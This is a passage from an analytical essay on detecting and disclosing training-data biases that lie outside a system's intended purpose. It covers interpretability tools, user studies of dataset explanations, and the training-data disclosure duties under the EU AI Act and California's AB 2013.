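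In 5,000 internet comments, this method found offensive language alongside mentions of race, gender and religion. In a dataset used to fine-tune the language model Tulu 3, it linked mathematical questions with answers containing the word "hope". The researchers looked at the examples and found the phrase "I hope it is correct". Tulu 3 had learned the phrase and sometimes used it in answers about programming too.

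This method comes closest to a search for out-of-scope bias, because it needs no task, label or suspicious output. A word search would take fewer resources, but it would miss a contemptuous remark made in ordinary words. But about 4,000 of the autoencoder's 65,536 units had no description, possibly because the company that supplied it had removed many harmful features, which an auditor looking for abuse would particularly want. Someone also has to read through the pairs of concepts and decide which ones matter.

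Researchers have used sparse autoencoders on image models too. *BlueGlass* (2025) reports that one unit in an object detector responded strongly to hands, apparently because of a spurious correlation. Researchers found the unit by looking at the pictures that activated each unit most. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) warns that unusual behaviour may be valid but rare, so experts often have to inspect it. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) adds that sparse autoencoders often fail on data unlike those they were trained on.

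Other tools depend on the declared task. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* looks for concepts that become more active when a program corrects one kind of classification error and less active when it corrects the opposite kind. *UNMASK* (2026) checks whether a text classifier still gives the label associated with a cue when that label is wrong. Neither requires the user to list biases, but both would miss a slur unrelated to the model's labels or errors.

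### An objection to post hoc explanation in general

In February 2026, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues argued in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that explaining opaque models after the fact is paradoxical. An explanation usually relies on a second, simpler model or on estimates of which features matter. If people could understand an explanation that was completely faithful to the original model, that model would not be opaque. An explanation of an opaque model must therefore be unfaithful, or nobody can know how faithful it is.

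This is a good reason not to treat a heat map as a full account of a decision. But an incomplete explanation can still be enough to answer a narrow question, such as whether a model relies on a visible tag. Afroogh and colleagues focus mainly on explanations meant to build users' trust, and they accept that the same tools can help developers find faults.

They would prefer experts to check a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes. This would better test whether the plant app names flowers correctly, but it would be no better at revealing an out-of-scope bias.

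### What each method could find

| Method | Bias it could find | What the user must already suspect or have |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | A visible pattern in the input that affects the output | An input that contains the pattern |
| Concept activation | Dependence on a concept that examples can illustrate | The concept and the output it affects |
| Ranking of training examples | Training examples that influenced an output | A suspicious output, or an input with the pattern, and usually the training data |
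| Classifier trained on explanations | Dependence on a pattern, even if the input doesn't contain it | The pattern, and many models with and without it |
| Comparison of top search results with the whole collection | Associations with anything a captioning program can name | A search term and a suitable collection of pictures |
| Sparse autoencoder applied to the data | Concepts that unexpectedly occur together, whatever the task | The data, and time to judge the results |

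If the slurs never affect the app's answers, a sparse autoencoder is the only one of these methods designed to look for such a pattern without starting from a suspicious output. It needs the captions, which the company may never have seen. Without them, a developer could change the background or the people in a photograph and see whether the species name changes. That might reveal an influence nobody had suspected, but it would not show what the captions contain.

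## Explaining the training data to the people affected

A company can also tell people in ordinary language what its training data contain. Such an explanation doesn't require a suspicious output, so it could mention the slurs in the plant app's training captions even if they never affect how the app identifies flowers. As with a datasheet, someone has to report the slurs, but lay readers also have to understand what the slurs mean for the app.

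### A datasheet for lay readers

In *Data-Centric Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2021) adapted the datasheet for people who use AI systems but may know nothing about machine learning. They chose the questions that seemed most relevant to these readers and sorted them into five categories: collection, demographics, recommended usage, potential issues and general information. The main screen briefly describes each category, and readers can open the ones that interest them.

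Anik's master's thesis, also called *Data-Centric Explanations* (2020), includes the full text of one explanation, for an imaginary system that advises judges on bail. Under "collection", readers learn that the data cover 11,757 defendants and come from a Florida sheriff's office. The demographics show that 79% of the defendants were men and about half were African-American. The recommended use is predicting reoffending in the United States, preferably in Florida. The potential issues include a 3.75% error rate in a random sample of 400 cases, because wrong names or birth dates had linked some people to the wrong criminal records. The general information mentions that nobody had obtained the defendants' consent.

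The questions about potential issues cover errors, ethical review and sensitive information, and end with a space for other comments. They leave out the datasheet's question about offensive content, so the plant company could answer every specific question truthfully without mentioning the slurs. Restoring that question would be an easy improvement. The form can miss even a bias that is central to the declared task. In the bail explanation, the entry under "any other comments" is "No", although the newsroom ProPublica had collected the records to investigate racial bias in an existing risk score.

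### Whether to show people the problems

Anik and Bunt first showed an early version of their explanations to 17 people, two of whom were experts in machine learning. Nine of the 17 did not know that machine learning systems can be unfair, and one reasoned that a computer program should be fair because computers are accurate. Sixteen thought the explanations could affect their trust in a system.

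The participants also rated each piece of information. Anik and Bunt then dropped the questions about a dataset's creators, funding and maintenance, which participants had understood but not found useful. A hiker would have little use for those answers, but the woman whose holiday photograph has a slur in its caption would need to know who maintains the dataset before she could ask them to remove it.

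One of the experts, who had built machine-learning systems, suggested leaving out the potential issues, but Anik and Bunt kept that category. The expert feared that people who saw a list of problems would always complain about the dataset, even if the system was fair. Without the problems, though, the explanation would be little more than an advertisement. The worry is especially reasonable for an out-of-scope bias, because a hiker who reads about slurs might wrongly conclude that the app misnames flowers. The company could reduce that risk by stating what it had tested and found.

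In their second study, 27 people read explanations for four imaginary systems. One system predicted reoffending and another recognised facial expressions, and the data for both had visible problems such as small samples, unbalanced groups and known errors. The other two systems, one for assessing university applicants and one for identifying speakers by voice, had data that looked fairly balanced. Median trust ratings, on a scale from 6 to 42, were 31.0 for the systems with balanced data and 26.5 for those with visible problems. Median fairness ratings, on a scale from 4 to 28, were 22.5 and 17.5 respectively.

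The trust scale combines six questions with seven-point answers, so the difference is about three-quarters of a point per question. The fairness scale combines four questions, and the difference is 1.25 points per question. Even with the visible problems, both medians were slightly above the middle of the scale. The systems themselves may explain part of the difference, because the visible problems always went with the same two systems, and people may distrust a program that gives bail advice whatever its data look like.

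The study also had no comparison group without explanations. Anik and Bunt left it out because earlier studies had found that people respond well to explanations, and because they preferred to test more kinds of system. Participants' ratings therefore show that people responded differently to the two pairs of explanations, but not whether reading any explanation raises or lowers trust.

In the interviews, five participants trusted the systems more simply because an explanation existed, which they took as a sign of openness. The other 22 said their trust depended on what the explanation contained. One of them appreciated the honesty about an error rate but still thought the rate was unacceptable.

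Eighteen participants found the demographic information the most influential. That information can help people spot underrepresentation, but it would not reveal the slurs. Most participants saw no need for explanations of low-stakes systems, such as video recommendations. Few hikers would probably open an explanation of a plant app, so a disclosure about its captions might matter more to journalists or to companies considering buying the system. Anik and Bunt suggest studying both audiences.

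They asked participants to imagine being a judge, a university administrator or a user, but never the defendant or the applicant. Two other studies came closer to studying the people such systems affect. *Better Together?* (2024) interviewed 43 people about explanations that covered data among other topics, and held two focus groups with people subject to such decisions. *Information That Matters* (2024) collected questions from people without AI expertise about systems for predicting employment and monitoring health, including questions about data.

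### Format and detail

In *Supporting User Critiques of AI Systems via Training Dataset Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2024) asked 39 people to criticise an automated hiring system after learning about its training data. Some read the information as a continuous story, and others used a question-and-answer format. The format affected what people emphasised, how accurate their criticisms were and how useful they found the explanation.

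According to Anik's online summary of the study *Does Explanation Presentation Format Affect How Users Assess and Understand AI?*, people with the question-and-answer format investigated only the problems they already suspected and missed others. This would be a serious weakness for the plant app, since hardly anyone would think to ask it about slurs. The summary may not be reliable, though. Its companion page on a later study, *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?*, reports that people preferred short explanations, but that study's published abstract reports that they preferred detailed ones.

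The later study, Anik and Bunt's *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations* (2026), compared summaries with detailed explanations, and explanations that showed everything at once with ones that revealed more on demand. The 32 participants rated trust, fairness and their own understanding higher when the explanation was detailed, and they preferred detailed explanations even though these took more mental effort. Revealing the information on demand did not effectively reduce the effort, but it made people feel they had learned more.

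In a workshop paper, *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI* (2026), Anik and Bunt warn against reading these results as a simple success. Mental effort for detailed explanations was moderate, averaging 3.5 on a seven-point scale, and Anik and Bunt were more concerned that people might overestimate how well they understood the system and then rely on it too much. They had tried to measure actual understanding by checking the accuracy of participants' criticisms, but this was a weak test because someone can name a plausible fault without understanding much, and participants drew different but defensible conclusions from the same information. Some also overlooked parts of the detailed explanation.

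The higher trust is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Both versions conveyed the same core content, so the extra detail did not make the system more trustworthy. Readers of the detailed version may have trusted the system too much, or readers of the summary too little. Anik and Bunt report that summaries sometimes left people uncertain and doubtful.

They suggest adding a label that states what an explanation can't establish. On the plant app, the label might warn that a description of the data doesn't show whether a particular identification is correct. They also recommend giving readers a next step, such as reporting a concern, which would help the woman in the photograph more than another page of statistics.

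### Information that reassures people about a biased system

*Explainability pitfalls* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2024) uses its title term for unintended harmful effects of explanations. It describes a study in which people watched robots cross a field of boulders and lava. One robot explained its moves only by displaying unlabelled numbers. People with a background in AI associated the numbers with logical thinking, and people without one took their own failure to understand the numbers as a sign of intelligence. The researchers had included the numbers in good faith, as a baseline for comparison.

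Facts about training data can have a similar effect. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026), the longest explanation mostly repeated information about a discriminatory model's training data, none of which revealed the bias. People who received it agreed with the model and trusted it more. The plant company could likewise publish a long, accurate description of its photographs that omits the slurs, and its users could end up more trusting than if it had published nothing.

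People's ratings of their own understanding would not reveal the problem. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), AI-written explanations of charts raised 128 people's average rating of their own understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 out of 5, and their trust from 3.76 to 4.01. The understanding ratings measure how well people feel they understand, which may not match how well they actually do.

Real understanding can reduce trust when a model is biased. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) found that people who better understood charts about biased models perceived more bias. Each extra point of comprehension went with 0.27 points more perceived bias, and each point of perceived bias went with 2.35 points less trust. Through perceived bias, an extra point of comprehension therefore went with about 0.63 points less trust. But people trusted a model more, and saw less bias in it, when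 they liked or agreed with its results, whether or not it was fair. A hiker who keeps getting the right species name may therefore have little interest in the captions.

People can miss bias even when they look at the data themselves. *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025) tested this with training data for an emotion-recognition system. Every happy face in the data was white and every unhappy face was Black. According to Penn State, most participants did not notice the bias unless they belonged to the group that the data portrayed negatively. Participants judged whether the system was biased mainly by its performance, and the plant app's performance would give people no reason to suspect the slurs. The company would do better to state that some captions contain slurs than to rely on people noticing them in a sample.

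### Telling people that a lending model is biased

In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2024), Goyal, Baumler and colleagues tested whether disclosing a bias changes people's decisions as well as their opinions. They asked 350 people to predict whether loan applicants would repay on time, with help from a model the researchers had deliberately biased against women. Some participants saw each applicant's gender, while others saw the applicant's college, a proxy for gender because some of the colleges were women's colleges.

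Every participant assessed ten applicants, learned that the model was biased, and then assessed ten more. In each batch, the model predicted that two of the five women and three of the five men would repay on time. The women's acceptance rate (40%) was therefore 67% of the men's (60%), well below the 80% that American discrimination law uses as a warning sign. Some of the participants who saw the applicants' colleges also learned which colleges were associated with women. Some participants saw an explanation of each prediction, a bar chart of how much each feature had contributed, while others saw only the prediction.

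Goyal and colleagues measured the fairness of decisions using the same ratio, calculated from the participants' own answers. The table gives the statistically significant changes.

| What the researchers added | Opinion of the model | Fairness of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations, with gender shown | Less fair | Worse |
| Explanations, with college shown | No clear change | Worse |
| Disclosure of the bias, without explanations | No clear change | No clear change |
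| Disclosure of the bias and the link between college and gender, without explanations | Less fair | No clear change |
| Disclosure of the bias to people who already had explanations, with gender shown | No clear change | No clear change |
| Disclosure of the bias to people who already had explanations, with college shown | Less fair | Better |
| Both explanations and disclosure, compared with neither | Less fair | No clear change |

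Telling participants only that the model was biased had no clear effect. When they also learned which colleges were associated with women, they judged the model less fair, but their decisions did not become significantly fairer. Goyal and colleagues suggest that participants couldn't correct individual predictions because they still didn't know enough about how the model used colleges.

Explanations on their own made decisions less fair, because people accepted fewer women. Feature attribution can show that a college lowered an applicant's score, but not that the college is a proxy for gender. Some participants seem to have treated the attribution chart as information about the college itself. One wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college".

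Among people who already had explanations and saw colleges, disclosure led to more women being accepted, whether or not people were also told about the link between college and gender. When they were told about the link, accuracy fell by about one percentage point. But people with both explanations and disclosure made no fairer decisions than people with neither, so disclosure mostly undid harm the explanations had caused. Disclosure didn't persuade everyone, and one participant wrote, "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

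Everyone received some disclosure between the two batches, so practice may account for part of the change. The results are still a good reason not to treat a lower fairness rating as proof that a disclosure helped anyone.

### Testing the disclosure of an out-of-scope bias

None of these studies disclosed a bias outside the declared scope. The lending model's bias affected its predictions, and the skewed set of faces was training data for recognising emotions. Anik and Bunt included some facts in their explanations that need not affect a system's accuracy, such as the lack of consent, but did not test the effect of those facts separately.

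The loan experiment would also need changes to work with the plant app. A lender who learns of a bias against women can accept more women, but learning about slurs in the captions gives a hiker no species name to correct. A useful experiment would have to measure other reactions and include people who don't use the app.

Suppose researchers divide participants among four versions of the app's documentation:

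1. There is no explanation.
2. An explanation describes the training data without mentioning any problem.
3. An explanation of about the same length discloses that nearly all the botanists' pictures came from Oregon, and that the app makes more mistakes in Florida.
4. An explanation of about the same length discloses that some captions contain ethnic slurs, and that tests found no effect on species names.

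Within each group, a third of the people imagine being a hiker, a third a landowner whom the county fined because of the app, and a third someone whose photograph appears in the data with a slur in its caption. That makes 12 subgroups. With about 100 people in each, or 1,200 in total, a comparison of two subgroups would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations. The explanations should describe the slurs without printing them.

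The participants would then identify plants in photographs taken in Florida, see the app's answers and decide whether to change their own. This would measure how far they rely on the app when it is right and when it is wrong. They would rate the app's accuracy separately from the company's conduct, and explain in their own words what the disclosed problem affects. They could also send a complaint or ask the company to remove a photograph. Finally, they would advise a second company on whether to use the captions in a program that describes photographs to blind people, or to pay more for a smaller set that someone had checked.

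Someone who thinks makers are responsible only for the declared purpose would expect people to use the app more carefully after the Oregon disclosure, but no differently after the slur disclosure. The expert who wanted to leave out the issues might expect people who read about the slurs to reject correct species names despite the test results, which would be a real drawback of disclosure. If simply having an explanation reassures people, even the group that reads about the slurs might trust the app more than the group with no explanation.

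If the main concern is the insult to people in the data, the disclosure should lower ratings of the company's conduct and increase requests for removal, especially among those who imagine being in a photograph, but leave reliance on the app unchanged. If the main concern is reuse, the disclosure should change the advice to the second company. Several of these predictions could be true at once, so a single question about trust would not be enough.

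The results would show how people react to the disclosure, but not whether the captions wrong anyone, since people can be wronged without minding or complain without having been wronged. People may also react differently to imagining a slur under their photograph than to finding one there. The researchers should recruit enough people from the groups that the slurs target to analyse their answers separately. In the experiment with happy and unhappy faces, an average over all participants would have hidden that Black participants saw more bias when all the unhappy faces were Black.

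## What the law requires developers to disclose about training data

Datasheets and model cards are mostly voluntary, and a company that fears a lawsuit has a reason to leave out a bias it knows about. The law can make disclosure mandatory. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires some developers to examine their training data for bias and others to publish a summary of the data. California requires a shorter summary from developers of generative AI (systems that produce text, pictures or other content).

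The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as programs that screen job applicants, and has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The plant app is neither, so the Act would not require the company to disclose anything about the captions. The university laboratory that published the captions would have no duty to disclose either, because the Act regulates AI systems and models, not datasets. Even a model would be exempt if the laboratory built it solely for research, according to a marked-up text of the Act from the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026).

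The Act imposes stricter duties on high-risk systems. Suppose another company uses the model that learned from the captions to build a program that ranks applicants for gardening jobs, partly from photographs of their earlier work. This program is high-risk because it helps decide who gets a job.

### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

"Intended purpose" is the Act's version of declared scope. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines it as the use for which the provider (roughly, the developer) intends a system, including the context and conditions of use. Instructions, technical documents, advertisements and sales talk all count towards it. If the plant app's manual warns against foraging but its advertisements show a salad of wild leaves, the company may have declared a wider purpose than it meant to.

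The Act also defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose. By that definition, the slurs can reduce the gardening program's performance only if they change its rankings.

"Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is use against the intended purpose that a developer could expect from ordinary human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. An example is the forager who eats what the app identifies as wild carrot. Article 9 requires developers of high-risk systems to assess the risks of both the intended use and such misuse.

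However, the definition covers only the misuse of a system. A company that copies the captions to train a program that describes photographs to blind people isn't misusing the plant app, because it isn't using the app. The Act therefore requires developers of high-risk systems to anticipate out-of-scope uses of those systems, but not what others might do with their data.

The law firm White & Case (2025) criticizes the definition of misuse for not explaining whose intention counts, the provider's, the deployer's or a third party's. This is only partly fair, since the definition of intended purpose names the provider. The firm is more convincing when it says the Act leaves terms such as "sufficiently representative datasets" unclear. Developers have to meet that requirement without knowing how representative their data must be.

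### Which biases a developer has to look for

The European Commission's *Article 10* requires developers of high-risk systems to manage their data in ways "appropriate for the intended purpose". They must consider where the data came from, how people labelled them, and what the data are supposed to measure. Considering what the data are supposed to measure would be useful for a variable like B in the Boston housing data, because a lender that used it would have to think about the assumptions behind the parabola.

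Developers must also examine the data for possible biases that are likely to affect people's health and safety, harm fundamental rights, or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. They must then take appropriate measures against the biases they find. This duty depends on a bias's effects, so it applies even when the bias does not lower accuracy.

Article 10 is much clearer about bias that harms the declared task. Data must suit the geographical setting where the developer intends people to use the system, so a company that trained the gardening program only on photographs from Portugal would have to consider whether it worked in Finland. Whether the company has to look for the slurs depends on how one reads the text, and there are at least three arguments that it does.

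Most straightforwardly, the slurs might affect the rankings. If the program scored a garden lower because a person of a certain appearance stood in the picture, the result could be unlawful discrimination in hiring. The company can't wait for proof of this, because Article 10 covers "possible" biases. But the bias also has to be "likely" to do harm, and the experiments on bias transfer did not include slurs in captions. A company could argue that it didn't need to search the captions, though a cautious one would.

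The second argument concerns the woman whose holiday photograph has a slur in its caption. A regulator could decide that the caption itself harms her fundamental rights, because EU law counts dignity and the protection of personal data among those rights, and Article 10 doesn't require the harm to come from the system's decisions. I don't expect this reading to prevail, though, because the rest of the article is about making data fit for a system's purpose.

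The third relies on the requirement that data be "relevant" to the intended purpose. The law firm Mishcon de Reya quotes a passage from the Act's preamble that applies this to labels too, and a slur is irrelevant to ranking gardeners. But the requirement more likely means that the dataset as a whole must suit the task, since a literal reading would make every irrelevant caption a breach.

The duty to examine data does not specify how much checking is enough. Ceccon and colleagues call policy wording on bias "rather vague", which gives developers flexibility but creates legal risk. They propose a data bias profile, a set of measurements of underrepresentation, label bias and proxies that a developer could calculate without outside information. The profile measures proxies by how well a program can predict a protected trait from the other columns in the dataset.

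In a case study with popular datasets, the profile helped predict the risk of discriminatory results. Ceccon and colleagues present it as a proof of concept. It could be useful for the gardening program's records of past applicants, but it would not reveal the slurs, because it measures only biases that tend to make a model treat groups differently.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 law reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), amended the Act. It lets developers of any AI system, including those outside the high-risk category, process sensitive personal data, such as people's ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct a harmful bias. They must have no other suitable data, keep the sensitive data secure, and delete them afterwards. But the new article "does not create any obligation" for these developers to look for bias, so the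 plant company may still choose not to, though it has one less possible excuse.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Omnibus postponed the duties for systems such as hiring programs from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Future of Privacy Forum, 2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028 as the start date for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

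### Who would see the records

If the gardening company examines its data and finds the slurs, it may have to record them. Developers of high-risk systems must write technical documentation that shows how they comply with the Act. Annex IV, which lists the required contents, mentions "datasheets" describing the training data, including their provenance and main characteristics. But it omits the most useful question in the original datasheet, which is whether the data contain anything that might offend people who view them directly.

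According to the Omnibus text, this documentation is for national authorities and for notified bodies, which are outside organisations that assess some products before sale. The public doesn't get to read it. An employer that uses the gardening program would receive instructions under Article 13, which must describe known circumstances that could put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk and, where appropriate, give relevant information about the training data. The employer would therefore learn about the slurs only if the company thought they mattered to the program's use. The Act does not require the company to send either document to the applicants or to the woman in the photograph.

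### The public summary of training content

According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, makers of general-purpose models must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content. They must also prepare technical documentation for authorities that ask for it, information for companies that build on the model, and a copyright policy. A model is general-purpose if it can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and other developers can build it into their own products.

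The technical documentation comes closest to addressing bias. Under Annex XI, it must include, where applicable, the methods used to detect identifiable biases. An authority could therefore learn how a company checked its data for bias, but not necessarily what the company found.

The public summary follows a template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). In the first of its three sections, on general information, developers name the model, tick a box for the size range of each kind of data, and describe the types of content and the languages. The ranges are so broad that Tiny Images, with 79 million pictures, would fall in the same one as a dataset of 900 million. Developers also describe other characteristics of the data, such as regional or demographic ones, but only if the information is readily available, relevant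 and practicable to provide.

The second section lists the sources. A developer must name and link to each "large" public dataset, meaning one that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its kind used in training. For licensed data, the developer has to do little more than tick a box. If the developer scraped websites itself, it must describe the types of website and list the top 10% of domain names by amount of content scraped. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer.

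Under these thresholds, developers could easily leave out the datasets and websites that matter most for out-of-scope bias. If a developer trained a model on all of LAION-5B and Tiny Images and measured size by number of pictures, Tiny Images would make up about 1.3% of the total, and the developer would not have to name it. A developer that scraped two million domains could leave 1.8 million of the smaller ones off its list, including an obscure forum full of abuse.

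In the third section, the developer describes how it respected copyright holders' wishes and what it did to remove illegal content. The Commission gives child sexual abuse material and terrorist content as examples. An ethnic slur in a caption is often legal, so a developer could complete this section fully without mentioning it.

None of the fields covers bias. Developers can describe it in the boxes for additional comments, but a summary can be complete without this. This is odd, because the European Commission says in the same document that the summary may help companies protect people from discrimination and researchers evaluate the harms associated with the data. A company that reads that a model learned from social media in six languages would have some reason to test it for bias, but would have to find any bias itself.

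The summary is more useful for tracing known problems, such as those the audits found in LAION-5B. The table shows what each duty would require for slurs that don't affect a system's intended purpose.

| Duty | Would the developer have to find the slurs? | Would it have to record them? | Who outside the company would see the record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 10 and technical documentation, for high-risk systems | Only if they were likely to harm safety or rights, or lead to unlawful discrimination | Probably, if it had to find them | Authorities and notified bodies |
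| Article 13 instructions, for high-risk systems | No separate search | Only if they could create a risk when people use the system | Organisations that use the system |
| Article 53 technical documentation, for general-purpose models | Not explicitly | It must describe any methods for detecting bias, but not clearly the results | Authorities, on request |
| Article 53 information for other developers | No | Only if they count as a limitation of the model | Companies that build on the model |
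| Article 53 public summary | No | No | Everyone |

### The first five summaries

Few companies had published a summary by January 2026. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, looked first for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI, and found none. They found four from smaller developers, and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 model that was not labelled a public summary.

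The assessment of the five documents used 242 measures, such as whether a summary names the large public datasets and whether the links work. Each measure received a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, with more weight for important information. The scores for clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness made up a transparency mark, and those for accessibility and ease of understanding made up a usefulness mark.

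| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% | 24.5% |

The results show that a small organisation can complete the template well, which weakens any claim that the work is too difficult for a large one. Microsoft's low marks are harder to interpret, since it may not have meant its document to satisfy the Act. But some of its answers were poor whatever the document's purpose. For example, it answered a question about public data by writing that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

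The measures follow the template, so a summary could score well without mentioning bias, and a high score does not show that the developer checked its data for it. Bria's summary had an advantage because the company reported using only licensed data, for which the template requires very little information. One evaluator scored each document and another checked the scores. Blankvoort and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tested their method with the summaries' intended users.

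A developer that modifies another company's model has to describe only the data it added, and link to the original model's summary if there is one. Bielik, for example, is a fine-tuned version of a Mistral model. SpeakLeash described its Polish and EU legal texts, but Mistral had published no summary, so a reader worried about bias transfer could not find out what the model had learned before fine-tuning. SmolLM3's summary also left out the details of an earlier model it was based on.

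The largest companies had not published summaries of their training data as of January 2026, but this is weak evidence of how they will behave under enforcement. The EU's AI Office gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models only on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models released before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to publish a summary.

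### Models with no single purpose

A chatbot can write a poem, translate a contract or answer a question about a photograph, so it is hard to say which biases lie outside its purpose. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act and GPAI* (2025) points out that the concept of intended purpose comes from product safety law and "sits awkwardly" with such systems. The concept is easier to apply to a product with a specific use, such as a toaster. If a chatbot's purpose is to help with almost anything, almost any bias in its training data is in scope.

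Companies can narrow an AI system's intended purpose through their terms of use. The magazine CEE Legal Matters describes a hypothetical case in which Microsoft forbids customers to use Copilot to filter job applications, but someone at another company uses it to screen CVs anyway. That company may have changed Copilot's intended purpose and so become the provider of a high-risk system without realising it. A lawyer quoted in the article warns that the rule could cause serious problems later.

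The Omnibus makes this more important for disclosure. When a company turns another developer's system into a high-risk one, that developer normally has to tell the company about the system's known limitations and ways it can fail. This duty doesn't apply if the developer has clearly prohibited the change. In the CV example, Microsoft's ban would shift responsibility to the customer and also free Microsoft from handing over its documentation under that rule.

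The exception is reasonable, because a developer shouldn't have to assist with a use it has forbidden. But it may leave the customers who most need a warning about bias with the least right to receive one. The duty to give other developers information about general-purpose models partly fills this gap. Annex XII, which lists the required information, covers the type and origin of the training data and how the developer selected and cleaned them, but does not mention bias.

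### California's AB 2013

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a high-level summary of their training datasets on their websites. The summary covers a dozen points, including the datasets' sources or owners, whether they contain personal information, and how they "further the intended purpose" of the system.

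The question about purpose has some value, because a developer that can't say why it used a dataset may not have looked at it. But the answer only has to explain why the data are useful, and an out-of-scope bias is by definition not one of those reasons. The company that makes the program for blind people could truthfully write that the captions teach its program to connect words with objects, without mentioning the slurs, even though the slurs matter a great deal to a program that describes people.

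Developers must also describe the types of data, which for labelled datasets means the types of labels. "English nouns" would probably be enough for a dataset like Tiny Images. They must also state whether they cleaned or modified the data, and why. A company would therefore have to mention some kind of filtering if it removed slurs, but could answer that it had done no cleaning if it left them in.

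The law sets no penalty, so enforcement would have to rely on other laws. In December 2025, xAI sued to block the law, arguing in part that it would force the company to reveal trade secrets. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued.

### Whether purpose is a good limit

Rules based on a system's intended purpose give developers a manageable list of things to check. A company that knows its program will rank gardeners can test it on gardeners, and a regulator can judge the tests against that same purpose.

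Limiting the search also saves money. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* identifies seven kinds of costs that explanations create, and argues that explanations are worthwhile for society only when their total benefits exceed those costs. The paper is about explaining algorithms, but the same test is reasonable for searches of training data. A small company might spend months reading captions to find a remark that never influences its product, when it would make more sense to spend that time on the errors that affect job applicants.

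The template also limits disclosure to protect trade secrets. A competitor could learn a good deal from the exact mixture of sources behind a successful model, so developers don't have to disclose it, and they can give less detail about licensed and private data than about public datasets.

As with voluntary documentation, these are better reasons to limit the search for biases than to withhold one that someone has already found. The template already has a box for other characteristics of the training data, and the Commission could add known biases to its examples without asking for more technical detail than it does now.

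The requirements are also less clear than promised. Developers still have to guess what "sufficiently representative" means, and companies can influence their own duties by how they describe a product, even when the description changes only who must be told about a bias.

Even a well-completed public summary would give the woman in the photograph only a starting point. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the summaries should help people with legitimate interests exercise their rights, and she certainly has such an interest. But she would first have to suspect that a model had been trained on her picture, then find the right summary, recognise the dataset in it, and search millions of captions for the one paired with her picture.
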